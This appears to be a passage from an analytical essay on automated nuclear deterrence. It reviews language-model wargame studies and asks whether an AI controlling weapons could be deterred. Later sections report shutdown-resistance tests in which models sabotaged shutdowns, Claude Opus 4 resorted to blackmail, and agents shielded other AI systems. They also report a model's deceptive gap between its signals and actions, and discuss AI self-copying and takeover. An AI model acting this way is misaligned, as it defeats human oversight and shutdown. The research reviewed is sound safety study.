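A more serious difficulty is that survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear launch at about 39% if NATO crossed the line, yet their average answer seems to have favored crossing it. In the first section's example, a 1% chance of retaliation was enough to deter. The MPs may have placed an enormous value on NATO's promise to Estonia, or pictured a single bomb on a distant base instead of a general war. They may also have entered a number without imagining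 what a 39% chance of nuclear attack would be like. A prime minister facing that risk would be dealing with frightened colleagues, new intelligence and calls from allies, and could respond quite differently.

The 39% figure is not absurd. During the war in Ukraine, American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons as high as 50% if its lines in the south collapsed. Western governments kept supporting Ukraine but limited their involvement.

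### Proving that the system is on

The experiment left out the hardest part of using an automated threat, which is convincing enemies that the system is on. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed this. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, point out that a real state is very unlikely to share the system's source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it.

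A government could instead demonstrate the system, warn its enemies privately, or announce publicly that the system was on. A public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, and enemies might confirm it through spies or intercepted messages. A demonstration could show that a computer can launch missiles, but not that the leader can't stop it. The long dispute over how automatic Perimeter is suggests how hard this would be to prove.

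Enemies would also have good reason to suspect a bluff. Suppose NATO has a 60% chance of intervening when Putin controls the weapons and a 51% chance when he appears to have automated them. Suppose also that if NATO intervened and the decision were still his, Putin would launch only 5% of the time. The nine-point difference matches the one found among MPs, but the other figures are invented.

| Putin's choice | Chance that NATO intervenes | Chance of a launch if it does | Overall chance of nuclear war |
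|---|---|---|---|
| Keep control openly | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Automate the launch | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| Pretend to automate | 51% | 5% | About 2.6% |

Real automation makes nuclear war 17 times more likely in this example, while only modestly reducing the chance of intervention. It would reduce the overall risk only if it cut the chance of intervention below 3%, and nothing in the survey suggests so large an effect. An aggressor who wants to survive is much safer pretending to automate, as long as nobody finds out. NATO can do this calculation too, so it should doubt the announcement, which may shrink the nine-point advantage.

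The announcement would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war and ready to gamble, or from an autocrat known to distrust his own officers. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that the target does not have to be certain the system is on. If automation raises the estimate of nuclear use by 12.3 points when people are sure the system is on, a 30% belief would raise it by about 4 points, assuming the effect is proportional to belief, which nobody has tested. A leader caught bluffing would find it harder to make the next claim believable.

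### When both sides automate

An automated threat works by leaving the last choice to the other side. If NATO had already set its own forces to strike automatically when Russia invaded Estonia, no choice would remain once the invasion began. The invasion would trigger NATO's strike, which would trigger Russia's launch, even if both governments wanted to stop. NATO's system might prevent the invasion if Russia knew about it and believed it would work. But if each side automated its threat in secret, or thought the other was bluffing, neither could back down.

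Two such machines could also start a war without an invasion. If each has a 1% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, and each responds automatically to the other's launch, the chance of a nuclear exchange is about 2%. Automated systems can also do damage quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value within minutes, though the market recovered more easily than a bombed city could.

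Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems. They call the effects they found "meaningful but modest", and they think the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias are too great for NATO countries to accept. They want governments to prepare for an opponent who makes an automated nuclear threat, by rehearsing their responses in wargames and announcing that they will impose sanctions on any state they find building such a system.

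The draft suggests that target governments could also declare in advance that they will not give in to nuclear threats. This might discourage an aggressor from making one, but it would also make it harder for a target government to back down, because its reputation would depend on standing firm. That matters if the aggressor's machine is already on, since only the target government can still back down at that point.

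## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people how they would respond to a machine that controlled nuclear weapons. Other researchers have had language models play or advise national leaders in simulated crises. A language model is an AI system, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, that learns from text and produces text in reply.

The best-known of these studies is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. He found that the models crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game and never made a concession. But his rules rewarded escalation and barely penalized being destroyed, so the results provide little evidence about whether the threat of retaliation would restrain such a system. Two other studies published in 2026 also tested one of his three models, which behaved very differently in each.

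### Earlier wargames

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study, examined what happens to deterrence when machines make some of the decisions. In its wargame of a conventional conflict, human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Until then, deterrence had largely involved people trying to understand other people, according to a summary republished by DefenceTalk. With autonomous systems, people also have to predict what machines will do, and machines have to interpret people and one another.

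In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran games in which language models, rather than people, controlled invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a game ended in nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. However, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) that this game offered no nuclear options.

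### How Payne's simulation worked

Payne wanted a longer contest in which each side could build a reputation. He had two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads and a cautious young president. State Beta had 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader known for dramatic gestures.

The players were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, which makes 21 games. They lasted 329 turns in total. In each turn:

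1. Both models wrote an assessment of the situation, the opponent's honesty and their own ability to judge it.
2. Both predicted the opponent's next move.
3. Both announced what they would do (the signal) and privately chose what they would really do (the action). The two could differ.
4. The program revealed both actions at the same time, so neither side could react to the other until the next turn.

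The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne had ranked from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw a description of each action but not its rank. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. A lead of 5 points won the game at once.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose an action at one of the nuclear levels, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The program told the model that this was an accident, but showed its opponent only the action.

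Nine of the games had no deadline and could run for 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won.

### How far the models escalated

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
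| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95% of the games. Peter Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes a New York Post headline that called the models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne tested no human players, so his study can't support the comparison.

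The figures for tactical use may also be a little too high. They include every action ranked at or above a tactical strike, and Payne ranked threats to destroy the enemy's cities above it. Three such threats came before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating move any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of the choices. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

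A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions. A side that conceded lost territory to any opponent that took a more severe action, and it gained nothing for avoiding a war. Most of the available concessions were also one-sided. The list of options did not include a bargain like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis, in which each government gave something up. The closest option was to offer a ceasefire.

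### Deadlines and the three all-out attacks

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models and crossed the tactical threshold only 17% of the time. With one, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, when whoever held more territory would take everything. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical strike and won. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two out of six with one.

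Payne hypothesizes that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model is adjusted to produce more of the kind they prefer. This may have set a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it.

The deadline may not fully explain the difference in behavior, since the scenarios that had one differed in other ways too. In one, the leaders were warned that the enemy meant to overthrow their government, and in another, that whoever struck first would probably survive. Whatever the cause, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have thought it much more restrained than it was in the games with one.

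All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately on the fourth turn of the scenario about a first strike, after writing that the window for pre-emptive action was closing. The other two cases were accidents involving GPT-5.2. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, and the program raised this one step to an all-out attack. In the other it chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the program raised this three steps. Claude often threatened to destroy the enemy's cities but never tried to.

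Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. If each nuclear-level move carries a 10% chance of an accident, at least one accident is more likely than not after seven such moves. With Schelling's roulette wheel, the enemy knows that the danger comes from chance, but Payne's models could not distinguish an opponent's accident from a deliberate choice, and they tended to treat accidents as evidence of aggression. The program prompted models to consider disclosing their own accidents to their opponents, but none ever did.

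### Threats and credibility

The models made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level moves. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents and more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance.

Most of the threats in these figures did not make the opponent back down. They did not necessarily provoke escalation, because the other 73% includes every case in which the opponent carried on as before. Some of those opponents may have been about to escalate further until the threat deterred them. Payne also doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, and without that rate readers can't tell whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

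One model also dominates the total. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to back them up, which its opponents noticed.

Payne claims that credibility can speed up a conflict. Deterrence theorists generally expect two sides that believe each other's threats to be careful. When Claude played against itself, each copy rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached the nuclear levels by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh.

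The opening section's condition for striking first, r × W > q × L − G, suggests how this could happen. If an opponent reliably does what it says, the chance that it will retaliate, q, rises, which discourages an attack. But if that opponent has made clear that it intends to advance, the chance that it will attack in any case, r, rises too. In Payne's game, a side that held back lost ground to one that pressed on, so a model that believed its opponent's threats had a reason to escalate further.

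A single game is weak evidence, however, and the other two games between copies of the same model do not fit the claim. The copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The copies of Gemini distrusted each other and reached the nuclear levels on the first turn. What a model is known for doing probably matters more. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's opponents learned to rely on its restraint and exploited it, even when GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force.

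Claude was more deceptive. At low levels of conflict its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at the middle and higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its moves. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time, and its responses described its unpredictability as a strategic asset, an idea similar to Nixon's madman theory. Gemini won a third of its games, the fewest of the three models.

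These descriptions rely partly on what the models wrote before each move, and that text may not explain why they made the move. GPT-5.2, for example, often wrote that its position was getting worse and then chose restraint again.

### What the players stood to lose

Payne's rules made L, the attacker's loss from retaliation, close to zero. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, and nuclear fighting wore them down faster, but civilian deaths and destroyed cities did not affect the score. The program counted an all-out attack as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn. If one side launched alone and gained enough territory, it won immediately, before the other side could retaliate.

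A better test would let the victim fire its surviving weapons before the game ended and heavily penalize any side whose cities were destroyed, regardless of the territory it held. This would show whether the models respond to the threat of punishment, which Payne's tournament could not.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. The alliance scenario included a warning that backing down would cause allies to defect, and the first-strike scenario stated that success required "decisive nuclear action". In one game, Claude cited a line from its briefing that the opportunity might not come again as a reason to press its advantage.

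Payne answers that the models received the same briefings and still behaved differently. Claude, for example, began one first-strike game by returning its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence about an enemy attack was uncertain. So the briefings did not dictate the moves, but the differences between the models do not show how any of them would play if destruction counted as a loss.

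The models also had no personal stake in the outcome, since nothing happened to them if their country was destroyed. The same is true of people in a wargame. Yet Reid Pauly, a political scientist who studied the records of American wargames from the Cold War, found that the officials and officers who took part were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They seem to have brought this reluctance from outside the game. The lack of a personal stake therefore doesn't by itself explain what Payne's models did. But Pauly's players weren't competing for points, and people might have been less reluctant under Payne's rules.

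### Advice to real countries

A much larger test, with no score and no opponent, produced far less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at the company Scale AI. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. It asks a model to recommend what a real country should do. They tested eight models:

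- Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, from American companies;
- DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B, from Chinese ones.

Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

The escalation questions had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

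The models' answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42%. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise identical. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear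 weapons first.

Some versions of the questions added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. GPT-5.2 reacted much less to this pressure than to the deadlines in Payne's games.

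Models that showed restraint in a crisis were not always cooperative on other questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate with arms control more often than five of the other seven did. The multiple-choice format may be partly responsible. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, 14 of the 24 answers on arms control rejected them, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The original questions had not allowed this kind of bargaining, which was also largely missing from Payne's list of actions.

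### Prompts in Japanese

Decision-makers can hold back for reasons other than fear of retaliation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed the threat of retaliation from a simulated crisis. Nine models advised Alpha, a country competing with its neighbour Beta for a resource called oranium. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed in advance, and each model chose only the last move, with Alpha's weapons already armed. A launch would guarantee victory. The models were told that there could be no retaliation and that Alpha's leaders expected to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

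In this test L is zero, so something other than L must explain why a model holds fire. Touchent put Alpha well behind, level or well ahead, and ran each situation 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table shows how often five of the models launched in English and in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha well behind | Level | Alpha well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
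| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 0% | 33%, 0% | 7%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched most of the time in every language. Launches were less frequent in Japanese only for models that sometimes did not launch in English.

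The language the model reasoned in seems to matter more than the language of the question. In a further test with Alpha well ahead, Touchent gave Sonnet an English prompt and told it to reason only in English or only in Japanese. Sonnet launched 93% of the time when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Differences in translation cannot explain the gap, because the prompt was the same.

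Sonnet's Japanese answers also mentioned moral costs and civilian deaths more often. In the main test with Alpha well ahead, 80% of the Japanese answers used such words, compared with 43% of the English ones. Only 1 of the 13 English answers that used them ended in a launch, compared with 11 of the 17 that didn't. Touchent thinks nuclear weapons are more strongly associated with their victims in Japanese texts, which is plausible but untested. Only one of the 8,646 written explanations contained the Japanese word for Hiroshima.

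When it reasoned in Japanese, Sonnet behaved as if it gave more weight to the harm of killing people needlessly. This is a weak basis for restraint, since a small change in the instructions can remove it. Instructing Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though the prompt was already in English.

### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, which makes it possible to see how much the test itself affects the result.

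| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a real country, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Win territory over up to 40 turns | Crossed the tactical threshold 17% of the time |
| Payne, with a deadline | Win territory within 12 to 20 turns | Crossed the tactical threshold every time |
| Touchent | Win a board game against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 93% to 100% of runs |

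The percentages measure slightly different things, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in one of Payne's games but only one when it answers a single question. Even so, they vary far too widely to support a claim about GPT-5.2's general willingness to use nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 escalated most when the instructions made winning the goal and when restraint meant losing or risking a loss.

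The studies do not clearly show that newer models are more restrained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use to a real country, whereas its successor, Sonnet 4.6, launched in nearly every English run of Touchent's game in which Alpha was behind. The two models took different tests, so these results do not show that the newer one is more dangerous. Payne, who expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, wants to repeat his tournament with each generation. Repeating the same test would be the best way to find out whether the models are changing.

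### Whether leaders would listen

Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, objects that this research studies something no government will do. He argues that political leaders are confident in their own judgement and would never hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to give up control. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that involved using AI for nuclear decisions.

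Singer also sees little military need for it. Armed forces want AI to find and hit moving targets quickly in a conventional war, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long in advance. He is more worried that AI will speed up arms races, mislead leaders, and guide weapons that leave leaders less time to think.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a president would let a language model order a launch, and Payne agrees that nobody is proposing it. Even for the Soviet Perimeter system, the obvious counterexample, the better evidence suggests that leaders delegated the decision to officers rather than to a computer.

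Singer goes further and thinks it most unlikely that a leader would even consult an AI about a nuclear strike. That claim is much harder to believe. A reader commenting on his essay asks whether a leader would really refuse to consult an adviser that knew more than any human and could predict events uncannily well, even as one among many. A leader may also receive a model's advice without asking for it, if staff use one to summarise intelligence or draft options.

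Other researchers saw this danger before capable language models existed. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a group of experts at RAND who worried that commanders might launch a strike on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. James Johnson argued in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020) that decision-support tools would be destabilising because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

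Singer notes that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If a language model produces those ideas, it can affect the outcome even if nobody follows it blindly. Automation bias would strengthen its influence.

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 40% of its answers to the same question, and a staff officer asks the question only once. If hearing that recommendation raises the chance that the leader makes the threat from 5% to 15%, the overall chance of a threat rises from 5% to 9%. The officer could reduce this effect by asking several times and telling the leader that the answers disagreed.

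The figures in this example are invented, because none of the three 2026 studies measured how much a model's advice changes what people decide. Jensen and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Researchers could study it by giving officials the same simulated crisis with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions.

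## Whether an AI system in control of weapons could be deterred

The language models in Payne's games controlled no real weapons and had nothing at stake. No existing AI system both controls nuclear weapons and pursues unintended aims of its own, so any account of how such a system would choose is conjecture. The available evidence comes from tests of whether today's models resist shutdown, and most of those tests used small tasks in simulated settings.

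An AI system with its own aims would differ from Kahn's machine or an automatic version of Perimeter, which would apply a rule that a person had chosen. Nothing can deter such a device once it is on, but an enemy can deter the person beforehand by threatening what that person values. No person chooses what a system with its own aims will do, so although a threat might stop a government from building one, any later threat would have to deter the system itself.

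Saying that a system "values" something means here only that its choices reliably favour that thing. It implies nothing about feelings.

### What a threat needs

A threat can satisfy the deterrence condition, q × L > G, only if the system has something to lose and someone can take it away. The system must also understand and believe the threat, because q is its own estimate of the chance of punishment.

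*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that deterrence would work on a powerful AI system outside human control. Such a system might not share the incentives that deterrence relies on, and once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect. The second reason is stronger, because a highly capable system would probably weigh costs better than most heads of government, but its opponents might have no way to impose them.

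Understanding deterrence is probably the easiest requirement to meet. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) noted that no chess or Go program had developed this understanding on its own. But language models learn about deterrence from text, and those in Payne's games wrote fluently about credibility.

A threat to shut down an AI system if it fires nuclear weapons is in one way more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Retaliating after a nuclear attack gains the survivors nothing, whereas shutting down the system would stop it from firing more weapons. But people who distrusted the system's aims would want to shut it down even if it had done nothing, which makes it much harder to meet Schelling's requirement that a threat come with a promise to spare an enemy who complies.

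*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes that developers deter AI systems by training them to believe that they may be living in a simulation, and that an overseer who sees every plan may end the simulation if they harm humanity. Switching off one system would not end the simulation, so the belief gives a system no reason to resist shutdown by humans. The idea is ingenious but highly speculative, and it would not deter a system that doesn't believe the story, which might well be true of one clever enough to take over a nuclear arsenal.

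### Three kinds of system

Suppose an attack would gain the system 10 units of value, and humans would then have a 50% chance of shutting it down. These numbers are invented, as are any others in this section that don't come from a named work.

If the system is indifferent to shutdown, threatening to shut it down will not deter it, however likely shutdown is. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes building such systems on purpose, because a system that places no value on its own continuance would have no reason to blackmail or deceive anyone to keep running. But a system that doesn't value running for its own sake may still need to run to achieve something else. To be indifferent to shutdown, it must also not care how long it has to pursue its goal.

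Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to behave this way, in work that the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that makes the game longer, for example five moves instead of two. An ordinary agent learns to press it because extra moves bring extra coins. Cullen's agents learn to choose each length about equally often, then to collect as many coins as they can in that time. The researchers measure this with

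neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

If an agent can choose between two lengths of time to run before shutdown, its neutrality is 1 if it picks each half the time and 0 if it always picks the same one. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up the benefits of working longer, however large they are. The threat of shutdown also can't deter a neutral agent, because it doesn't change what the agent does, so people are safe from the agent only while they are able to shut it down.

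If it is shut down, a system that values continued operation only as a means to its goal loses whatever it could have achieved with more time. Suppose this is worth 100 and attacking brings a 50% chance of shutdown. The expected loss is then 50, which is more than the 10 it would gain by attacking, so it does not attack. The loss would be much smaller if the system had nearly finished its task, or if another system would carry on the work. The system may also expect humans to shut it down even if it stays peaceful. As with the risk of an accidental Russian launch in the survey experiment, only the extra risk from attacking can then deter it. If the chance of shutdown without an attack is 45%, attacking adds only five percentage points. The expected loss from attacking is then 5, so the system attacks.

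If an AI system runs as many copies, it may be unclear whether they count as one system. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think that even millions of copies are best described as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Losing one copy would then matter little as long as others could pursue the same goal. If humans have an independent 50% chance of disabling each of four copies, they have only about a 6% chance of disabling all four. But the copies might depend on the same power grid or type of chip. If there is also a 20% chance that a single measure would stop them all, the chance of disabling all four rises to 25%. If each copy valued only its own operation, humans would need to threaten only the one that controlled the weapons.

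| Type of system | Loss (L) | Extra chance of that loss if it attacks | Expected cost of attacking | Deterred from a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to shutdown | 0 | 50% | 0 | No |
| Needs to run to reach its goal | 100 | 50% | 50 | Yes |
| Needs to run, but already expects a 45% chance of shutdown | 100 | 5% | 5 | No |
| Four independent copies | 100 | 6% | 6 | No |
| Four copies with a shared weakness | 100 | 25% | 25 | Yes |

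### Why a system might try to keep running

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that self-preservation is useful for a very wide range of goals, so a capable system would probably seek it even if nobody had given it that aim. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". If the argument is right, a system has a reason to resist shutdown, which could lead it to attack people, but its opponents can try to deter it by threatening its survival. They lose that option if the argument is wrong, though the system also has one less reason to attack them.

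Thorstad thinks the argument that an AI system would resist shutdown needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. A system may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting what people want, may conflict with staying on. It therefore might not try to keep running just because that would help with one goal. Many goals would also be much harder to achieve after a catastrophe, so a system might accept shutdown to avoid causing one.

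In 2024, Elliott Thornley gave a more formal argument about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone will press it, or press it itself. He proved that, under six assumptions about how the agent chooses, it will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the results it expects from staying on, and will press the button itself if it prefers those it expects from being off. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation, because it is evidence that carrying on could do harm and because the agent may care about the request itself. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when asked. This is a fair objection to the claim that most systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, but it applies less well to the system imagined here, which may give no weight to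 what people want.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued from evolution that practically every entity first learns to survive. *Why Do Some AI Models Refuse to Be Switched Off?*, by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, summarises the psychologist Peter Marshall's objection that natural selection is not an instruction to any individual rabbit to stay alive. A rabbit must also constantly rebuild its body to stay alive, so continuing to exist means something different for a rabbit than for a machine.

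Training can affect how a model treats its own continuation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on answers that argued against shutdown, for instance because it would lose unfinished work, and then tested them in 36 simulated conversations. Training on answers written as if the model had a personal stake produced the strongest self-preserving behaviour. Developers may therefore be able to raise or lower how much a system values its own continuation, which nobody can easily do to an enemy leader. Raising it to make the system easier to deter would be a bad idea, though, because the system would also have more reason to resist shutdown.

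### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in scenarios that threatened them with shutdown. In one, a model could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. With no ethical way to prevent the shutdown, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, according to *Existential Indifference*. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way to preserve the model's goal. Models may have treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve, and some reasoned about their value to the organisation instead of their own interests.

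In a simpler test, a model works through mathematics problems and learns partway that asking for the next one will shut it down. The researchers check whether it interferes with the shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran this test on thirteen models and published the results in 2026. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports the results of an earlier version that Google DeepMind repeated in 2025. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes a similar test, run by the Chinese safety organisation Fangcun AI in October 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Sabotaged Its Shutdown Mechanism*. The table shows how often five of the models failed to comply.

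| Model | Told only that a shutdown was coming | Also told to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 88% to 95% | 2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 88% to 95% | 0% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 88% to 95% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 93% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39% | 2.56% |

The Gemini figures are not directly comparable with the others, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a brief look around before complying.

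Clearer instructions reduced the resistance further. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when Schlatter's team told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs once Google DeepMind made the priority clear, even when the message added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after it had finished its task, as a system would if it valued running only as a means to finish its work.

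Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the models' resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive did. A reader commented on the post that the models had still worked out that staying on would help them, and that clear instructions had merely outweighed this reasoning. A member of the team replied that the reasoning concerned one assigned task and was no evidence of a general tendency to self-preservation. The reader's point matters more for future systems, since instructions might not outweigh the reasoning in a system with longer-term goals. But the team was right that its experiment did not show a general tendency. Gemini also often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so its behaviour is a weak guide to what it would do under a real threat.

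In October 2026, the Bulgarian news site Actualno described an experiment in which researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford asked AI agents to shut down another AI system. The agents tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3% of cases, and did so more often when it seemed more final. If AI systems protect one another, a threat against one could bring others into the conflict.

The other report concerns a model that OpenAI used as a research assistant. *OpenAI's Internal Model Considered Restarting Itself* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site ITHome, says the model learned from a workplace conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. The model considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea, wrote handover notes and warned the researchers that the service would be interrupted. An OpenAI safety researcher said that this did not amount to misalignment, though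 a model that prepares for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

None of these tests used shutdown as a punishment for misbehaviour, so none measured deterrence. Researchers could offer a model some gain for breaking a rule in a simulated task, then vary the chance that a violation would lead to shutdown. If violations fell as that chance rose, the threat would be deterring the model, at least in the simulation.

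### What a nuclear war would leave

Nuclear retaliation might punish the wrong party. If an AI system in charge of American missiles fired at Russia, the Russian response would fall on American cities. That response would harm the system only to the extent that it destroyed data centres, power stations or factories the system needed, so a threat that frightens people might do little to deter the system.

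The less the system relied on human industry, the less it would lose in a nuclear war. Suppose an attack would gain it 100 units of whatever it valued. If it would lose 900 units in a nuclear war because the war would wreck the power grid and chip factories it needed, a chance of war above about 11% would deter it. If it had its own power and robots to repair its equipment, it might lose only 50 units, and even certain retaliation would not deter it. Deterrence could therefore weaken as automation advanced.

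RAND's 2025 work on extinction also suggests that nuclear war would be a poor way for a system to get rid of people. ConsumerAffairs reports in *RAND Scientist* that the researchers judged nuclear war unlikely to cause human extinction and considered pandemics a bigger threat. After a nuclear war, the system would probably face angry survivors, with its power supply and spare parts destroyed. A pandemic would leave the machinery intact but with no one to run it, so a system's need for human workers might protect humanity better than its need for infrastructure does.

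People could instead threaten to cut off the system's electricity or communications. Salib and Goldstein cite another RAND study from 2025, by Michael Vermeer, on the possible need for a global internet shutdown. Cutting off these services would deprive the system of something it needs, but it would also disrupt hospitals, payments and food supplies. The system might doubt that governments would carry out the threat, much as a nuclear attacker might doubt that survivors would retaliate. The system could also threaten people with far greater losses than they could inflict on it, which would give it the advantage in a game of chicken.

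### Giving the system something to gain from peace

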